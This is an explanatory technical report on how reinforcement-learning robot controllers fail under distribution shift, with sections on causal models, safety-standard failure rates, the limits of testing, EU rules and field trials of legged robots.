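# Robustness of reinforcement learning in safety-critical robots: failures under distribution shift and the evidence for causal methods

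## Learned robot controllers, distribution shift and causal models

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. In robotics, it produces a policy, which is a function, usually a neural network, that maps the robot's observations to its actions. The training algorithm tries actions, scores the results and adjusts the network to make high-scoring actions more likely. Four-legged robots controlled by such policies have walked over difficult terrain, and drones controlled by them have beaten human champions in races.

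Learned robot controllers, called policies, can fail when conditions differ from those in training. For example, a floor may be more slippery than any floor in training, or a motor may have worn. This difference is called distribution shift, and conditions outside the range or combinations that training covered are called out-of-distribution. Robustness is how well a policy keeps its performance, or avoids failure, over a stated set of shifts. It matters most in safety-critical robots, whose failures can injure people. One proposal for improving robustness is to build policies on causal models, which describe what causes what rather than only what tends to occur together.

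### The reinforcement learning loop

Suppose a robot arm has to push a block onto a mark on a table. At each moment, the state includes the positions and speeds of the arm and block, the block's weight, and the table's friction. The robot seldom has access to the whole state. It receives an observation, such as a camera image, its joint angles and a force sensor reading. The policy computes an action from the observation, here a motor command. The world then moves to a new state, and the robot gets a reward, a number that the designers have assigned to outcomes, such as 1 if the block comes to rest on the mark and 0 otherwise. The loop repeats, often many times a second, until the attempt (an "episode") is over.

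A reward scores a single step. The return adds up the rewards of a whole episode, with later ones counting for less. Da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey, write the standard objective as

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

where $\pi$ is a policy, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number below 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one.

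The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over all random outcomes, with each situation weighted by how often it occurs in training. This weighting leaves a policy that maximises the average vulnerable to distribution shift. The policy can do badly in situations that were rare in training, and it has no performance guarantee in situations that never arose.

### Practice in simulation

Most robot policies are trained in a simulator. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, explained that the algorithms often need too much data to learn on a real robot and are often not safe enough to try on one. One benchmark of simulated games in their survey allows 25 million training steps, which would take a robot arm acting twenty times a second about two weeks of continuous operation. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality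 Gap in Robotics*, add that hardware is expensive and needs human attention, and that physical trials can't be repeated exactly. A modern simulator runs thousands of robots in parallel on graphics processors, faster than real time.

Running the resulting policy on a physical robot is sim-to-real transfer, and the transfer is "zero-shot" if the policy gets no further training. Since every simulator is an approximation, even a successful transfer is a distribution shift. Aljalbout and colleagues separate the reality gap, which is the difference between the simulated and the real world, from the performance gap, which is the difference this makes to a given policy:

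$$G_{\text{perf}}(\pi) = \left| J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi) \right|$$

with $J$ for the expected return. The two need not go together. A simulator can be wrong about things that hardly affect the task, and a policy that tolerates the errors will transfer anyway.

Other simulation errors do reduce performance on the real robot. When a legged robot accelerates a joint quickly, the battery's voltage drops under the load and the motor delivers less torque than the same command would in simulation. Simulators rarely model this, because the voltage also depends on the battery's temperature and age. Training can also make modelling errors more harmful, because it favours whatever scores well in the simulator, including behaviour that works only because of an error, such as a contact force that no real surface would return.

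Domain randomisation, the most common answer, trains the policy on a broad range of simulators instead of one carefully tuned one. The training program draws new values for masses, friction, delays, lighting, textures and sensor noise in each episode. Because the return is averaged over these draws, a policy that depends on one particular value of friction scores poorly, and training moves it towards behaviour that works across the range. Kirk and colleagues explain that a wide enough range makes it more likely that reality falls in or near it. Some versions widen the range step by step as the policy succeeds.

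Designers using this method can randomise only what their simulator represents, so an effect that nobody modelled stays outside the range, however wide it is. They also choose whether to draw the settings independently or in fixed combinations, which matters a good deal for causal questions. This report later examines the evidence on how well the method performs against causal alternatives.

### What can change

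Kirk and colleagues classify distribution shifts by which part of the formal problem varies: the starting state, the dynamics, the observations or the reward. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a collection of more than sixty simulated test tasks, classifies them by where a disruption enters the loop between agent and environment. For physical robots, it helps to separate six kinds of change.

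A robot's observations can change even when its environment does not. Real depth cameras lose data at the edges of objects, and their measurements become less precise with distance, whereas many simulators add random noise of a fixed magnitude. A robot that learned to grasp from simulated depth images then receives real images with missing data.

A shift in dynamics changes the effect of an action. *Dreaming of Many Worlds* (2024), a study of context-aware policies, illustrates this with a wheeled robot, treating load mass, terrain friction and wheel torque as joint causes of the robot's velocity. With a heavier load, the torque that used to move the robot at walking pace moves it much more slowly.

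Disturbances come from outside the robot and may last only a moment, as when a gust of wind hits a drone or a person bumps into a robot arm. In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019) model abrupt forces as interference with the robot's actions. In one version, an adversary replaces the intended action with some fixed probability, and in the other, the adversary adds a perturbation to every action.

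The robot's own body can change through wear, damage or a replaced part. The test suite of Gu and colleagues includes walking robots with altered legs and a torso lengthened from 0.3 units in training to 0.5. Mathematically, this is another change in dynamics, but it deserves separate treatment because it affects the robot in every task and place.

Goals can also change between training and testing. *CausalWorld* (Ahmed, Träuble et al., 2020) simulates a three-fingered robot that handles blocks. A tester can train a policy to push one block along the floor, then test it on stacking two. The reward changes while the physics stays the same, so the policy needs some description of the new goal to have a chance of succeeding.

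The last kind of shift is the hardest to notice. Correlations between variables can change while each variable stays within its familiar range, so a safety check that inspects one variable at a time would miss the change. In *Seeing is not Believing*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2023) built a simulated door-opening task in which the position of the handle was correlated with the position of the door during training, then changed the pairing for the test. Kirk and colleagues call such cases "combinatorial interpolation", meaning that familiar values appear in unfamiliar combinations.

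Real deployments mix these kinds of shift. Rain at night, for example, changes both the camera image and the wheels' grip. The available tests cover the kinds unevenly. Of the 55 simulated environments in the 2021 survey by Kirk and colleagues, 29 varied the observations and 19 the dynamics, and only one varied the dynamics alone. They attribute this to effort, since new colours and layouts are easier to program than a physics engine with adjustable laws. This bias is a problem for robots because the damage they do is physical.

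### Three meanings of robustness

*Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the field has no agreed definition of robustness, collects several from the literature and proposes another. The definitions differ mainly in how they combine results from many environments into an overall assessment. Let $J(\pi, c)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ in environment $c$, where $c$ lists everything the tester varies, such as friction, lighting or leg length.

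An average is the simplest choice, and it is the one that Kirk and colleagues adopt:

$$J_{\text{avg}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p}\left[ J(\pi, c) \right]$$

The distribution $p$ describes how common each environment is. If $p$ matches the conditions of use, the number predicts long-run performance. But $p$ is often unknown, and a rare environment has little effect on the number, no matter how badly the policy behaves in it.

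The worst-case definition ignores how common the environments are:

$$J_{\text{worst}}(\pi) = \inf_{c \in U} J(\pi, c)$$

Here $\inf$ is the lowest value over a set $U$ of allowed environments. $U$ usually contains every model of the dynamics within a distance $\sigma$ of the training model. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (2026) also lets the rewards deviate, within a separate budget. Ding and colleagues point out that a small $\sigma$ leaves out changes that do occur, while a large one admits so many unrealistic environments that the policy becomes too cautious to be useful. They also argue that a set extending equally in all directions suits random noise but not a real change in which a few variables move a long way together. They instead build their set by varying the distribution of a hidden common cause, and derive the changes in the other variables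 from that.

A third approach reports performance under stated interventions, that is, under changes the tester makes deliberately. Ahmed and colleagues give each variable $i$ of their block simulator two separate ranges, $A_i$ for training and $B_i$ for testing. To find the effect of block mass, the tester takes mass from its $B$ range and leaves everything else in its $A$ range:

$$J_i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[ J(\pi, c) \right], \quad c_i \in B_i, \quad c_j \in A_j \text{ for all } j \neq i$$

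The result is one number per variable. These numbers show where a policy is weak, but they don't cover changes the tester did not think of, and testing variables one at a time can miss problems that appear only when two change at once.

These definitions can rank the same two policies in opposite orders. Suppose a warehouse robot drives on dry floors 95% of the time and on wet floors 5% of the time. The first policy completes 90% of its trips on either floor. The second completes 99% on dry floors and 20% on wet ones. The second is better on average (about 95% against 90%) but far worse in the worst case (20% against 90%). A test that changes only the floor, from dry to wet, gives the same 20% for the second policy and also identifies the cause. Which figure should count depends on criticality, the severity of the harm that a failure can cause, which may range from a late parcel to a crushed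 foot. For safety work, one can replace the return with the probability of failure in all three formulas, provided that the worst case then takes the highest value instead of the lowest.

### Causal models, by way of a block

A structural causal model is a set of equations, one for each variable, in which a variable's direct causes and some random noise determine its value. In the notation of Zeng, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Causal Reinforcement Learning*,

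$$x_i = f_i(pa_i, u_i)$$

where $pa_i$ ("parents") are the direct causes of $x_i$ and $u_i$ is the noise. Each equation describes a mechanism of its own, so one of them can change while the others stay put. An ordinary statistical model of the same data has no such parts.

The block-pushing robot described earlier handles light and heavy blocks equally often. A heavy block needs a hard push to reach the mark, and a light block needs a gentle one. The robot cannot observe weight directly, but it has two clues. In training, a block's colour matches its weight 90% of the time. A force sensor touches the block before the push and reads its weight correctly 80% of the time. The errors in the two clues are independent, so a block with the wrong colour is no more likely than any other to get a wrong reading.

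These figures do not show why colour is correlated with weight. We assume the reason is that the supplier makes solid and hollow blocks and paints each type a different colour. The full model is then as follows.

| Variable | Direct causes | Mechanism in training |
|---|---|---|
| Type | none in the model | solid or hollow, equally often |
| Weight | type | solid blocks are heavy, hollow blocks are light |
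| Colour | type, painting errors | red for solid and blue for hollow, with 10% errors |
| Force reading | weight, sensor errors | "heavy" or "light", with 20% errors |
| Push | colour, force reading | hard or gentle, according to the policy |
| Result | weight, push | on the mark if the push suits the weight |

As a graph, the model has arrows from type to weight and colour, and from weight to the force reading. Arrows also run from colour and the force reading to the push, and from weight and the push to the result. No arrow joins colour and weight, because neither affects the other. They correlate because they share a cause, the type of block. A common cause like this is called a confounder, though Zeng and colleagues use the word only for common causes that nobody observes, while Ding and colleagues' definition covers any common cause. The correlation between colour and weight is spurious,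 meaning that it holds in the training data but may not hold when conditions change.

An intervention sets a variable from outside and leaves the other mechanisms alone. Take a block at random and paint it red. This cuts the arrow from type to colour, since the brush now decides the colour, and it does nothing to the weight. The standard notation marks the difference with the operator "do":

$$P(\text{heavy} \mid \text{red}) = 0.9 \qquad P(\text{heavy} \mid do(\text{red})) = 0.5$$

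The left-hand figure applies when someone finds a red block, and the right-hand figure applies when someone has just painted a block red. Drilling out a block and filling it with lead is an intervention on weight. It changes the force reading and the push needed to move the block, but not the block's colour.

A change of supplier alters the model in the same way. Suppose the new firm makes the same two types of block but paints them whatever colour is available. This removes the mechanism that ties colour to type, and with it the correlation between colour and weight. Solid blocks are still heavy, the sensor still responds to weight, and heavy blocks still need a hard push. Relations that stay the same while other parts of the system change are called invariant mechanisms, and causal methods are used in the hope that a policy built on them will keep working after the change. In training,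 though, colour is the more accurate clue, and ordinary reinforcement learning cannot detect that it is also more likely to fail when conditions change. The theory includes a calculation of what a policy gains and loses by following each clue.

Invariance is always relative to a particular change. If the new blocks were lined with felt underneath, friction would rise and the old match between push and weight would fail. If most of the new blocks were light, the sensor would be as accurate as before for each weight, but a "heavy" reading would be less reliable because a larger share of those readings would be errors about light blocks. A causal graph shows which mechanisms are separate, but whether a given change leaves one of them intact has to be checked empirically.

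Counterfactuals go a step further than interventions and concern what would have happened in one particular episode had one thing been different. Suppose a robot pushed a red block hard after its sensor read "light", and the block shot past the mark. Would a gentle push have worked? Da Costa Cunha and colleagues describe a three-step procedure for answering such questions. The first step is to infer the hidden facts of the episode. A hard push overshoots only with a light block, so the block was hollow, the sensor was right and the paint was misleading. The second step is to change the push to a gentle one while keeping those facts fixed. The third is to work out the result, and here the block stops on the mark. An intervention would only have shown how gentle pushes work on blocks in general.

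Confounding can also arise between an action and its result when a policy learns from recordings of someone else. For example, a human operator might lift each block to feel its weight before choosing how hard to push it, while the log records only the colour, the reading, the push and the result. Every hard push in that log succeeds because the operator used hard pushes only on heavy blocks. A robot that pushes randomly chosen blocks hard will succeed half the time. A robot that learns from its own trials avoids this confounding because it has access to everything that determined its choice of action, but it can still wrongly rely on colour.

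One way to put causal ideas into a policy is through its representation, the internal encoding that the network computes from raw observations. A causal representation is one meant to capture the causal variables of the environment or the relations between them. A disentangled representation uses separate components for separate factors, for instance one number for colour and another for weight. That is convenient, but it carries no information about which factor causes what. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues state the property that many causal methods aim for as a condition on an encoding $\phi$ of the state $S$:

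$$P_e(R \mid \phi(S), A) = P_{e'}(R \mid \phi(S), A)$$

for every pair of environments $e$ and $e'$. Given the encoding and the action $A$, the reward $R$ follows the same distribution everywhere. Between the two suppliers, an encoding that keeps the force reading and discards the colour meets the condition, so long as the share of heavy blocks stays the same. An encoding that keeps both does not.

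Discarding a variable works only when the task doesn't need it. Ding and colleagues call a correlation a "distraction" when one of the two variables is irrelevant to the task, as with colour. In their door task, the robot has to know where both the handle and the door are, so they class the correlation as a "composition" correlation. No choice of features will remove this problem, and the policy has to learn from somewhere that the two positions can vary independently.

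## Why robustness requirements rise with the severity of failure

Engineers usually define risk as the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. If a warehouse robot breaks a £20 parcel on one trip in a hundred, the expected loss is 20p per trip. If the same robot can also injure someone, at a cost of £200,000 in treatment and compensation, it must injure no more than one person per million trips to keep the expected loss from injuries at 20p per trip. The tolerable failure rate is ten thousand times lower because the harm is ten thousand times as severe.

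Safety standards sort failures into classes and set a maximum rate for each class. They do not depend on putting a price on injuries such as a crushed foot, and few people would accept such a price.

### From severity to a failure rate

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US aviation regulator's guidance for makers of large aircraft, gives the most explicit scale. A major failure significantly reduces safety margins and may injure passengers. A hazardous failure may kill or seriously injure a small number of people other than the flight crew. A catastrophic failure kills two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The allowed rate falls by a factor of a hundred with each step up in severity, to about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

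The International Federation of Airworthiness explains where the one-in-a-billion figure comes from. Faults in aircraft systems once caused about four accidents in every ten million flight hours. Regulators set a target of less than one, assumed that a large aircraft has about a hundred potentially fatal failure conditions, and allowed each a hundredth of the total, or one failure per billion flight hours. This limit is less strict than it looks. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of such a failure in a given critical system, and each aircraft has many of these systems.

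Robots in factories and warehouses come under different schemes. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). ISO 13849, which is specific to machinery, has five performance levels. Designers assign these levels to individual safety functions, such as stopping an arm when someone opens a gate, not to the whole robot.

| Scheme | Level | Dangerous failures per hour |
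|---|---|---|
| ISO 13849 | a | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ |
| ISO 13849 | b | $3 \times 10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ |
| ISO 13849 | c | $10^{-6}$ to $3 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| ISO 13849 | d | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ |
| ISO 13849 | e | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ |
| IEC 61508 | SIL 1 | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ |
| IEC 61508 | SIL 2 | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ |
| IEC 61508 | SIL 3 | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ |
| IEC 61508 | SIL 4 | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ |
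| FAA | major | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-5}$ |
| FAA | hazardous | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-7}$ |
| FAA | catastrophic | $10^{-9}$ or less |

The ISO 13849 bands come from *Performance Level (PL)*, a page in a manual by the equipment maker Schneider Electric. The SIL rates apply to functions that work continuously or often. For a function that acts rarely, such as an emergency shutdown, the target is set per demand, and SIL 2 allows up to one failure in a hundred demands.

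Software developers seldom show compliance by measuring a failure rate, and Littlewood and Strigini note that the aviation figure left out software faults altogether. Developers usually follow stricter practices for more critical software instead, as Littlewood and Strigini (2011) described in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, which revisits their paper two decades later. They found it astonishing that users of IEC 61508 still had no agreement on what reliability a developer can claim from following these practices. This matters for learned policies because their errors are more like software faults than the failure of a worn relay. The errors are present from release and appear whenever an input triggers them.

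### How much testing a failure rate takes

Suppose that a policy fails in each trial with probability $p$, and that the trials are independent. The chance of getting through $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. After such a run, the 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

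The last step uses the fact that $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. Showing that a policy fails less than once in 100 trials takes about 300 failure-free trials, which a laboratory can run in a few days. A single failure raises the required number of trials to about 470.

By the same rule, showing that a failure rate is below one in a million per hour takes about 3 million hours without a failure. One robot would need 342 years, and a thousand robots running day and night would need 125 days. The policy cannot change during that time, because a retrained policy is a new one with no record.

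*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of continuous driving at 25 miles an hour. Real cars will have some fatal crashes, and estimating their death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. By 2016, Google's test cars had driven 1.3 million miles.

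Butler and Finelli had reached a similar result for flight software in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They calculated that if a system met a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, testers running ten copies of it would wait about 114,000 years, on average, for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait 114 years.

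They also examined a possible shortcut, which is to plot the falling failure rate as developers test and repair the software, then extrapolate to the point where it becomes acceptable. In one experiment, removing six bugs had cut a program's failure probability from 0.98 per input to less than 0.001. If that trend continued, the program would reach the aviation target after 23 repairs, but the last bug would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini found diminishing returns in real data too. In tests of a command and control system, total running time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold.

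Their own argument begins with an observer who knows nothing about the failure rate. After $t_0$ hours without a failure, this observer should put the probability of surviving another $t$ hours at

$$P(\text{no failure for } t \text{ more hours}) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

When $t = t_0$, the probability is one half, so a robot that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of completing another 1,000. An observer who starts with a strong belief that the system is reliable can claim a higher probability, but that belief needs its own evidence. Such evidence exists for conventional machines. For example, an engineer can load a steel beam well beyond its working stress and infer that it will hold under less. Software has no equivalent test, because its failures come from particular combinations of events rather than from too much of one thing. Neural networks may be smoother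 than ordinary programs in some respects, but a policy's success in heavy rain doesn't show that it can handle a puddle.

These arguments have limits. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system which handles one input a day, but can be tested at ten inputs a second, could be shown to meet the aviation target in 1.3 years of testing. Testing can be sped up far less for a policy that issues motor commands many times a second. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argued that developers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini themselves rejected the idea of a fixed numerical limit. The failure rate that testing can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much testing its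 makers can do. Demonstrating a rate of one failure in 10,000 hours, the upper limit of performance level a, takes 30,000 failure-free hours, which a hundred robots could complete in under two weeks.

Simulation could shorten the testing time. A simulator that runs 4,000 robots in parallel at ten times real speed would complete 3 million hours in about three days. Littlewood and Strigini accept that faster computers have made very long tests feasible, but they point out that the doubt then moves to the test equipment. For a robot, that equipment is the physics simulator, and the reality gap limits how far a bound found in simulation applies to the real machine.

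### What distribution shift does to the bound

The rule of three assumes that every trial comes from the same conditions as later use. Strigini made this assumption explicit in an exchange quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, where he defended the RAND calculation as a correct inference provided that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. The 1993 paper had already warned that a reliability figure applies to a program in a particular environment, and that nobody knew how to convert it to another environment.

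A small calculation shows how much depends on this. Let a robot fail at a rate $p_0$ per hour in the conditions its makers tested and $p_1$ in shifted conditions, and let $q$ be the share of its working time spent in the shifted ones. The overall rate is

$$p = (1-q)\,p_0 + q\,p_1$$

Suppose that 3 million clean hours have shown $p_0$ to be no more than 0.000001. In shifted conditions the robot fails once every ten hours, so $p_1 = 0.1$, but these conditions make up only a thousandth of its working time, or less than nine hours a year if it never stops. Then

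$$p = 0.999 \times 0.000001 + 0.001 \times 0.1 \approx 0.000101$$

The robot fails at about a hundred times the rate estimated from testing. Shifted conditions account for 99% of the failures, so eliminating every failure in the tested conditions would prevent only one in a hundred. To bring the total down to twice $p_0$, the makers would have to cut $p_1$ from 0.1 to 0.001, or limit the robot's time in shifted conditions to about five minutes a year.

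More testing helps only if it includes the shifted conditions. If the tests matched real use, 10,000 hours would contain about ten shifted hours and, on average, one failure, so testers would soon find the problem. Even 3 billion hours without a failure would provide no information about $p_1$ if the tests left those conditions out. Matching real use is hard for a robot that will work in many buildings, and $q$ can change after release, for instance when a customer moves the robot to a loading bay where the floor gets wet. Testers can also search deliberately for conditions that cause failures. This finds some failures that random trials miss, but it does not measure how common the conditions are.

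Two practices follow from this. One is to state the conditions along with the rate. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) makes this a basic rule because no system can be dependable under all conditions. The other is to do without a rate where nobody can estimate $q$. The FAA did this for some cabin safety equipment, such as emergency escape systems. Evacuations vary too much for it to define scenarios and assign probabilities to them, so it requires particular design features or specific reliability demonstrations instead.

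### Average return and its tail

The standard training objective, average return, is poorly suited to targets like these. Take a delivery robot with two possible policies. The careful one earns a return of 10 in every episode. The quick one earns 10.5, except that in one episode in 10,000 it hits someone, for which the designers have set a return of −1,000. The quick policy's average is

$$0.9999 \times 10.5 - 0.0001 \times 1000 \approx 10.4$$

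so ordinary reinforcement learning prefers it. The designers could raise the penalty to −10,000, which would reverse the order. But the training algorithm learns about collisions only from episodes that contain one, and a batch of 1,000 episodes has a 90% chance of containing none. Most updates would push the robot towards going faster.

Tail measures give the worst outcomes more weight. The best known is conditional value at risk (CVaR), which averages the return over only the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes. For a return $Z$ it is

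$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \max_b \left\{ b - \frac{1}{\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\max(b - Z,\, 0)\right] \right\}$$

The best value of $b$ is the cut-off that separates the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes from the rest, and the formula subtracts the average shortfall below it. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 gives the ordinary average, and as $\alpha$ shrinks the measure approaches the worst case. With $\alpha = 0.05$, collisions make up 1 in 500 of the episodes included in the average. The quick policy then scores about 8.5 and the careful one 10, so their ranking reverses even though the penalty is unchanged.

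CVaR is also directly connected to distribution shift, because it equals the lowest average return that reweighting the training episodes can produce if no episode becomes more than $1/\alpha$ times as likely. A policy with a high CVaR at $\alpha = 0.05$ will therefore still perform well if conditions that were rare in training become up to 20 times as common. This protection doesn't extend to conditions that never occurred in training, because reweighting can't make them any more likely. Estimating CVaR also requires more data as $\alpha$ shrinks. At $\alpha = 0.001$, only one in a thousand episodes contributes to the estimate.

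Another approach keeps the average return as the objective and adds a limit on the probability of failure, much as a standard would. Designers then don't have to express an injury in units of reward. However, the limit is defined over the distribution of training episodes, so the mixture calculation applies to it too.

### What the rules require of learned controllers

European Union law now addresses learned controllers directly. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, and to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. The article lists backup and fail-safe plans as ways of achieving robustness, but it sets no maximum failure rate.

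The Digital Omnibus, an amending law published on 24 July 2026, changed the timing and scope of the AI Act's high-risk duties. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The larger change for machinery is that the Omnibus moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of the Act's first annex, which lists the product laws the Act works alongside. Only a few of the Act's provisions apply directly to Section B. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that the European Commission must now write the relevant AI requirements into machinery law, in time for them to apply from 2 August 2028.

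Legislators made the change because manufacturers faced two overlapping sets of duties for one safety component. Caroli (2026), in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*, reports that the dispute over industrial AI nearly derailed the negotiations, with the European Parliament seeking to exempt every regulated product sector. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* argues against the change, using the example of a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a person stepping out from behind boxes and leaves no record that could be used to find the cause. The article argues that, until the Commission acts, no AI-specific duties equivalent to those removed apply to such a component.

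The criticism is fair about data governance and quality management, but the Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, does have rules for learning systems. It requires outside assessment of safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. It also requires the control systems of self-evolving machines to keep to a defined task and movement space, and to allow safety-related decisions to be recorded. The wording leaves some doubt about whether these rules cover policies whose networks stay fixed after training, which most robots in this field use.

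Technical standards are at an earlier stage. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, has more detailed requirements for safety functions such as protective stops and speed limits. A manufacturer can meet these with conventional electronics and leave the learned policy outside the safety function, where the rates in the table do not apply to it. For AI inside a safety function, ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, separates components that existing functional safety standards can cover from those that would need additional methods and those for which no adequate methods are known. The report gives only guidance, but ISO and IEC have been preparing a specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, that would set requirements. In aviation, the European regulator EASA published the second issue of its machine-learning guidance in 2024. It covers supervised and unsupervised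 learning and leaves reinforcement learning for later.

### Exposure, human backup and a safe stop

Even within the standards, the required failure rate depends on more than severity. Under ISO 13849, according to the supplier's guide from boxic24 (2026), designers determine the required performance level from three factors: how severe the injury could be, how often people are exposed to the hazard, and whether they can avoid it. A hazard that can cause serious injury may need anything from level c to level e, depending on the other two factors. The upper limits on failure rate for levels c and e differ by a factor of 30. A hazard that can cause only minor injury, but with frequent exposure and no chance of escape, needs the same level c as one that can cause serious injury but is rarely encountered and easy to avoid.

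The reasoning fits into one formula. Let $H$ be the tolerable rate of a given injury, $e$ the share of time that someone is within reach, and $b$ the probability that a backup, human or automatic, prevents the injury after the policy has failed. The policy may then fail at a rate of up to

$$\lambda_{\max} = \frac{H}{e\,(1-b)}$$

Suppose $H$, the tolerable rate of harm, is one in ten million per hour. If someone is always within reach and there is no backup, the policy itself has to meet that rate, and showing that it does would take 30 million hours of testing without a failure. If people are nearby a tenth of the time and a protective stop works 99 times in 100, the policy may fail once in 10,000 hours, and 30,000 hours without a failure are enough. The severity of the harm sets the same $H$ in both cases, but the policy may fail a thousand times as often in the second. This is why developers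 add safety filters and stops before they try to perfect a policy.

The gain depends on the backup working when the policy fails, but distribution shift can make both fail together. If low sun blinds the camera that the policy uses, it may also blind the camera that triggers the stop. If $b$ falls from 0.99 to 0.5 in such conditions, the tolerable rate there drops from one in 10,000 hours to one in 500,000. Littlewood and Strigini describe the same effect in software. Programs that different teams write independently for the same task still tend to fail together, because some inputs are hard for all of them. For this reason, the FAA does not rely on calculated probabilities alone. It generally requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, and it requires designers to look for events that could disable several backup channels at once.

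Human backup has its own limits. The FAA classifies a failure as hazardous if it overloads the crew so much that they cannot be relied on to do their tasks accurately. A failure is therefore more severe when it leaves people less able to help. In the forklift example, the driver brakes in time, but only metres before impact and with no warning that the automatic system has failed.

Robots cannot always stop safely. An industrial arm with good brakes can halt almost anywhere, but a drone that cuts its motors falls, and a walking robot may fall too. For these machines, the policy or a simpler controller that takes over from it has to keep working through the failure, so their software must be more robust than the arm's for the same severity of injury.

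Exposure also grows with the number of machines. Americans drive almost 3 trillion miles a year, so the rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles amounted to 32,719 deaths in 2013. A robot model that sells a million units needs a lower injury rate than a prototype to keep the expected number of injuries the same. But the requirement can be looser than severity suggests when the robot replaces something dangerous. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of robotic surgery, where human surgeons are known to be quite prone to failure. A moderately dependable robot could reduce the present risk, partly by making possible some operations that a human surgeon could not perform.

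## Failures recorded in field trials and deployments

Most published field trials of controllers trained with reinforcement learning last minutes or hours, far too short to show that a controller meets the failure rates that safety standards require. The trials do show some changes in conditions that have stopped physical robots, and some that the policies handled.

### Walking robots

The best-documented trials used ANYmal, a four-legged robot, in forests, on a mountain and underground. In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020) gave it a blind walking policy, which senses the robot's joints and body motion but uses no camera. They trained the policy in simulation on rigid ground such as hills and steps. They first used reinforcement learning to train a "teacher" policy that had exact data on the terrain, contact forces and friction.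 They then trained a "student" policy to imitate the teacher's actions using only the sensors on the real robot. The student controlled the robot outdoors, so its results reflect both reinforcement learning and imitation learning, as do those of its successor, described below.

The learned policy walked through mud, snow, vegetation and running water without further tuning, although the simulator contained none of them. In a forest, a conventional controller often failed at loose branches, thick vegetation and mud, while the learned policy never did. Indoors, the researchers attached a 10 kg load, 22.7% of the robot's weight, which they had never simulated. With this load, the learned policy still climbed steps of up to 13.4 cm, while the conventional controller could not climb any.

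The university team CERBERUS also used the policy in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a US defence agency's competition in which robots search underground courses for objects. In the Urban Circuit, a round before the final, the policy controlled two robots in four 60-minute missions, and Lee and colleagues report no controller failures.

Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, added a terrain map that the robot builds from laser or camera measurements. During training, they varied the robot's mass and the friction under its feet, and deliberately corrupted the map. The map had large offsets in 30% of the student's training episodes and was too noisy to use in another 10%. The robot then walked a 2.2 km Alpine trail in 78 minutes without falling. At the challenge's final in September 2021, four robots running this policy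 covered more than 1,700 m, also without falling.

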